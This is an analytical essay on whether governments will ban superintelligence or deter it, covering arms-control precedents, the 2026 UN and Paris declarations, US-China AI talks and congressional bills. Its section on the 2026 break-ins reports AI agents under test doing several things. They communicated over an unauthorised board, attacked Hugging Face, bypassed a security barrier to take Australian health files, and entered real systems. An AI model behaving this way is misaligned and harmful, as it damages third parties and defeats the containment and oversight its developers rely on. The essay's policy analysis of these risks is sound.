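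Patell and Guest don't think the United States has to remove all doubt about whether it would attack, because its rivals may also be unsure whether AI could give it overwhelming power. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States destroyed it as an independent state and 20 if it started a war to prevent this. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power, it would prefer war whenever it saw more than a 20% chance of being attacked with that power. If it saw only a 50% chance of the United States gaining that power, it would tolerate up to a 40% chance of being attacked once the United States had it. Several imperfect measures might therefore be enough together, such as regular diplomacy and rules on respecting sovereignty in the documents that govern AI systems' behaviour.

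A foreclosure guarantee could make a preventive war less likely, but it would not address the fear that nobody could control a superintelligence. It would also still require inspections, because rivals would need to know that there were no secret AI systems, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. A government willing to allow that would already have accepted one of the hardest parts of a compute cap. A promise not to build superintelligence would also be easier to check, because rivals could look for large projects without having to judge how a finished system would behave.

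### How far the comparison holds

Most successful arms control has dealt with weapons whose harm people had already seen. Fallout from nuclear tests had harmed fishermen and contaminated food before the 1963 treaty, and landmines had injured civilians for decades before the treaty banning them. Nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 provides at least one precedent for acting early, since it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. But those weapons offered little that missiles on the ground didn't already provide, so governments gave up much less than they would by forgoing superintelligence.

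Private companies also lead AI development, while governments controlled the weapons in all four cases. A treaty would therefore need domestic laws and regulators to enforce it. A company that broke a ban on its own could still cause an international crisis, because rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

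Private ownership could make a treaty easier in one respect. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to reveal fewer secrets at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in national security. An ordinary commercial data centre fits that description, but this advantage will shrink as armed forces rely more on AI companies. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Governments that wanted inspections could keep military work in separate buildings. Even then, they would not want limits on military uses to deprive them of valuable civilian ones, as Vaynman and Volpe observe about technology in general in *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

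The most serious difference is that a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might be irreversible. The United States had six years to resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the world survived almost two decades of secret Soviet work on biological weapons. In Gan's example, governments have about six to 12 months to respond to an AI breakout. Many treaties rely on reputation and gradual sanctions, which are much less useful if the violator could soon stop caring about either.

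Coe and Vaynman's point about margins still applies. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much less when both sides already have many. A rule that forbids only superintelligence is like the complete ban, since the first violation could be decisive. If a compute cap were set far below the dangerous level, some cheating could occur, and governments could argue about it, before anyone reached that level, provided that governments lowered the cap as algorithms improved.

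## How far governments have moved toward a ban or toward open threats

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. Governments cited such break-ins that autumn when they signed statements on AI and opened new talks. Almost everything they agreed on concerns testing and communication, and very little of it forbids anything.

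### The break-ins of 2026

In the largest incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

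In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

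*中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, describes another case, in which a security barrier stopped an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data in June. The agent then found a way into the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

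A similar delay would leave governments less time to respond to a breakout. In Gan's model, they have 12 months to respond at the start of a pause, and a delay of almost three months would use up about a quarter of that. After two years the window is shorter, and the same delay would use up half of it. OpenAI eventually reported the break-in, but a government running a secret project would not make such a report.

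None of these systems was a superintelligence, and in Anthropic's four cases a human mistake had given the models access to the internet. Campaigners for a ban conclude that companies shouldn't build anything more capable until they can contain what they have. Most governments have instead acted on the view that companies need stronger containment and better tests.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

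On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the Hugging Face attack. The same day, a group of leaders brought together by Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
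2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

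The Call does not prohibit anything. It describes testing before release as mandatory, but it addresses that request to companies, which can't make testing mandatory for their competitors. The signatories also avoided saying whether anyone should build superintelligence. They asked for human "direction, oversight and control" of AI, which supporters of Amodei's slowdown could accept as easily as supporters of a ban.

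*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) refers to 22 countries. The original list has 22 signatures but covers only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and one signature is from the president of the European Commission. The 20 countries include Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remained open to other leaders, so later totals may be higher. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list.

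Twenty countries are about a tenth of the UN's members, well below the third at which norms have tended to spread quickly. Which countries are missing matters more than how many signed. The Netherlands signed, and as ASML's home country it could do a lot to slow AI development, but the Call has no provision for countries to withhold equipment from a project that crosses a threshold.

The third request comes closest to what a ban would need. An institution that set standards and enabled verification could help develop a treaty's definitions and inspections. But the signatories asked only that states consider creating it, and they gave it no power to stop a project or punish a violator. If a threshold were crossed, the institution would respond by holding a meeting. If governments placed that threshold at the start of an intelligence recursion, discussions would begin after the response window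 had opened.

Governments can create an institution before they agree on a prohibition. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957. Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, for signature in 1968. If a similar process for AI started now and took as long, it would produce a treaty around 2041.

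Supporters of a ban welcomed the Call but recognized that it wasn't a ban. Aguirre, who now heads FLI, wanted every country to make companies prove that their systems were controllable before developing them, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to close their markets to companies that couldn't meet basic safety requirements. A large group of countries could do this without American or Chinese consent. An excluded company would lose customers, but this wouldn't stop a company that valued superintelligence more than its foreign sales.

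### The American refusal

At the General Assembly the next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Two leading American companies were therefore asking for more international coordination than their own government would accept.

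A few days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI.

This objection applies most directly to the institution in the Call, or to Yudkowsky and Soares's 15-member council, where other countries could outvote Washington. It applies less clearly to MIRI's draft treaty, which gives the United States a veto. But Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A veto would not address this second objection, since even a treaty that Washington controlled jointly with Beijing would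 stop American companies from extending their lead.

The administration has also made the subject harder to discuss. On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The official term now covers ordinary chatbots as well as systems that greatly outperform people, so an American official who understood the word that way would read a proposal to ban superintelligence as a proposal to ban the whole industry.

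### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. In San Francisco in 2023, the two governments first agreed to hold official talks on AI, and they met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and established a formal dialogue in Washington in September.

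The United States and China published almost identical texts about their September agreement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In the American version, the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's new term, but the Chinese text refers to AI throughout.

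China's official list of summit outcomes, People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places the AI agreement seventh of eight. The list does not limit what either country may build. According to the list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

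China and the United States have held at least one session of their AI dialogue, if a session within trade negotiations counts. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during their latest trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This is consistent with both official texts, which refer to the November session as the "next" one.

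It is less clear whether that session took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but this was not the technical exchange their governments had announced.

The subjects for that exchange were modest. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). China welcomed the talks (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

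### What an incident channel could do

American commentators compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Like the incident channel, the hotline did not ban anything. The superpowers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that same month, but they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for five years, while the United States and China have not started negotiating limits on AI.

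The two governments have also left out most of the details that would make the new channel useful. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, had told CCTV by early October that he understood the channel was already running. By mid-November, public statements still didn't identify who would staff it or what would happen after a warning.

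A channel for reporting accidents would help little against cheating, because a government would be unlikely to use it to disclose its own secret project. But it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese government network, as OpenAI's did in Australia, Beijing might suspect that the break-in was deliberate. A prompt explanation could calm the situation, but only if the company had noticed the break-in and told its government.

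Deterrence and a ban could both start with communication of this kind, which MAIM and the early stages of MIRI's plan each call for. But neither September text commits the two countries to give notice of large training runs or to start tracking chips, as the early stages of MIRI's plan would.

### Shenzhen and the control of weapons

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulations and would not allow them.

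Bessent gave a more specific account of the meeting in the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), published by AsiaOne. He said the presidents agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That agreement extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

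If both governments keep to it, the understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, but it doesn't limit how capable the AI may be. A country could keep a person in charge of every missile and still build superintelligence. It could also attack a rival's data centre, as long as a person gave the order. Covert hacking might not count as a major military action.

A recent near miss suggests that human involvement guarantees little. According to CCTV, CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying nuclear material. People took part at every stage, but an analyst still passed on a chatbot's misidentification of the cargo. An officer caught the mistake just before the operation, after taking another look and discovering that AI had helped produce the report.

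The United States took a more forceful step three days before the summit, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. This was the clearest prohibition among the American measures towards China that autumn, but it neither bans superintelligence nor threatens sabotage. It limits China's supply of chips while leaving the United States free to continue developing AI. Like earlier export controls, it could lengthen the response window, but it also gives China more reason to make its own chips.

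Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He rightly saw no conflict between that aim and human control of weapons. A compute cap would conflict with staying ahead, because it would limit the American lead.

### The Paris declaration

Ten days before the Shenzhen summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on AI with about 50 participants, many by video. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories included six countries and ten companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Bessent took part, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

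A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were new to the list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer on it. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the declaration is open to new signatories, which probably explains the additions.

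The table combines the original signatories of the September Call with the Dutch list.

| What the government signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| The Call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| The Paris declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
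| Neither | China, United States |

In the declaration's most demanding promise, developers of frontier models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to build ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That scope matters because an intelligence recursion would happen inside a company, probably before it released anything. But each company decides when to shut a model down, and the promise can't cover models that other people have already downloaded.

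The signatories also agreed to work towards common evaluations, publish the results that aren't sensitive, and share information about serious incidents. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, whom Scher considers among the best sources of information about secret projects. These measures could help with verification later, although no signatory agreed to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

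Companies promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. A country with strict standards could use this promise to hold a company to them, but the declaration itself sets no level of risk that every country must refuse. The French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. The declaration is also more cautious in one respect than the September Call, which asked states to explore a new institution. The Paris signatories only saw value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help.

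### Three bills in Congress

National laws could forbid more than these declarations do. The Sanders bill and its British counterpart would ban superintelligence outright. By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three other major proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

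The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

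None of the three would forbid superintelligence itself. They would let officials forbid particular models, a power officials could use often or never. Approval at release would also come late if an intelligence recursion happened inside a company. The power to limit the growth of capabilities addresses this danger more directly and resembles the speed limit Amodei has proposed.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so they would begin in mid-2028 if that happened in January 2027. By then, the computation needed for a given ability would have fallen about fivefold at the slower rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, and about 15-fold at the faster one. The regulator could allow for this when setting its limits, but it would be dealing with very different models from those the Act's sponsors knew.

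None of the proposals is law, and any that members of Congress have formally introduced will lapse in January, as the Sanders bill will. Trump opposes strong regulation, so he is unlikely to sign one. Even if he did, it couldn't stop a project in another country.

### The search for open threats

A government that had chosen deterrence might declare that it would sabotage any foreign project that began an intelligence recursion, or adopt MAIM as official doctrine. The September Call, the Paris declaration and the Chinese list of summit results contain no such threat. But these are cooperative documents, which leaders rarely use to threaten one another.

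Some official policies that aren't aimed at superintelligence would still make sabotage easier. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the US Department of Defense said it would "defend forward" by disrupting malicious cyber activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. A government with that doctrine already has a reason to work inside foreign networks. But the strategy was a response to hostile hacking, and a country doesn't attack anyone by training an AI system in its own data centre.

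Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres are also a poor example of MAIM, because Iran was fighting a war, not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. American chip controls are closer to MAIM's purpose, since they deliberately slow a rival. But they are lawful trade restrictions and apply whether or not China is approaching a red line.

Bessent's insistence on an American lead also fits poorly with MAIM, which would leave American projects open to sabotage too. Washington could threaten Chinese projects while protecting its own, but that wouldn't give Beijing the assurance that makes mutual deterrence stable.

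Governments can keep sabotage and threats secret, and they could do the same with a threat against an AI laboratory. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to creating Stuxnet. In December 2024, American officials met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. Four months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Americans had understood ambiguous Chinese remarks as an admission of the hacking and a warning over Taiwan. If that account is right, one government made a serious threat to another, and the public learned of it only because somebody talked to a newspaper.

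A lack of leaks would be only weak evidence that Washington and Beijing are not privately threatening each other's AI projects. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that they are, and that such threats would have a 20% chance of becoming public within a year. A year without any leak should lower the first estimate only to about 26%. Unclaimed sabotage might be no easier to detect.

### Which way the record points

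A ban is much easier to detect than deterrence because governments have to declare it. When two major countries have signed no prohibition, outsiders can be confident that none binds them, but not that the two aren't deterring each other. Counting public documents may therefore overstate how popular declared rules are, since they would dominate the count even if both governments relied mainly on spies and hackers.

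The published steps lean towards declared rules. Within seven weeks, 24 governments had signed at least one of the two autumn texts, and the United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. But none of these steps limits either country's computation, research or capabilities. The most ambitious idea is an institution that could verify limits. Most of the countries that support it have no frontier laboratories, and the country with the leading laboratories openly opposes it.

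A supporter of a ban could answer that campaigns usually start with declarations from states with little to give up, and that the incidents persuaded many leaders to act within a few months. A supporter of MAIM could point out that Washington has accepted the parts of the record that also serve deterrence, such as the incident channel and the military memorandum, and has refused the rest. Both readings fit the evidence so far. They would diverge if the United States and China began to give notice of large training runs, because the notices would mainly be useful for checking limits or choosing targets, and each government would have to tell the other which purpose it intended.

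Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has already asked the other members to leave AI alone.
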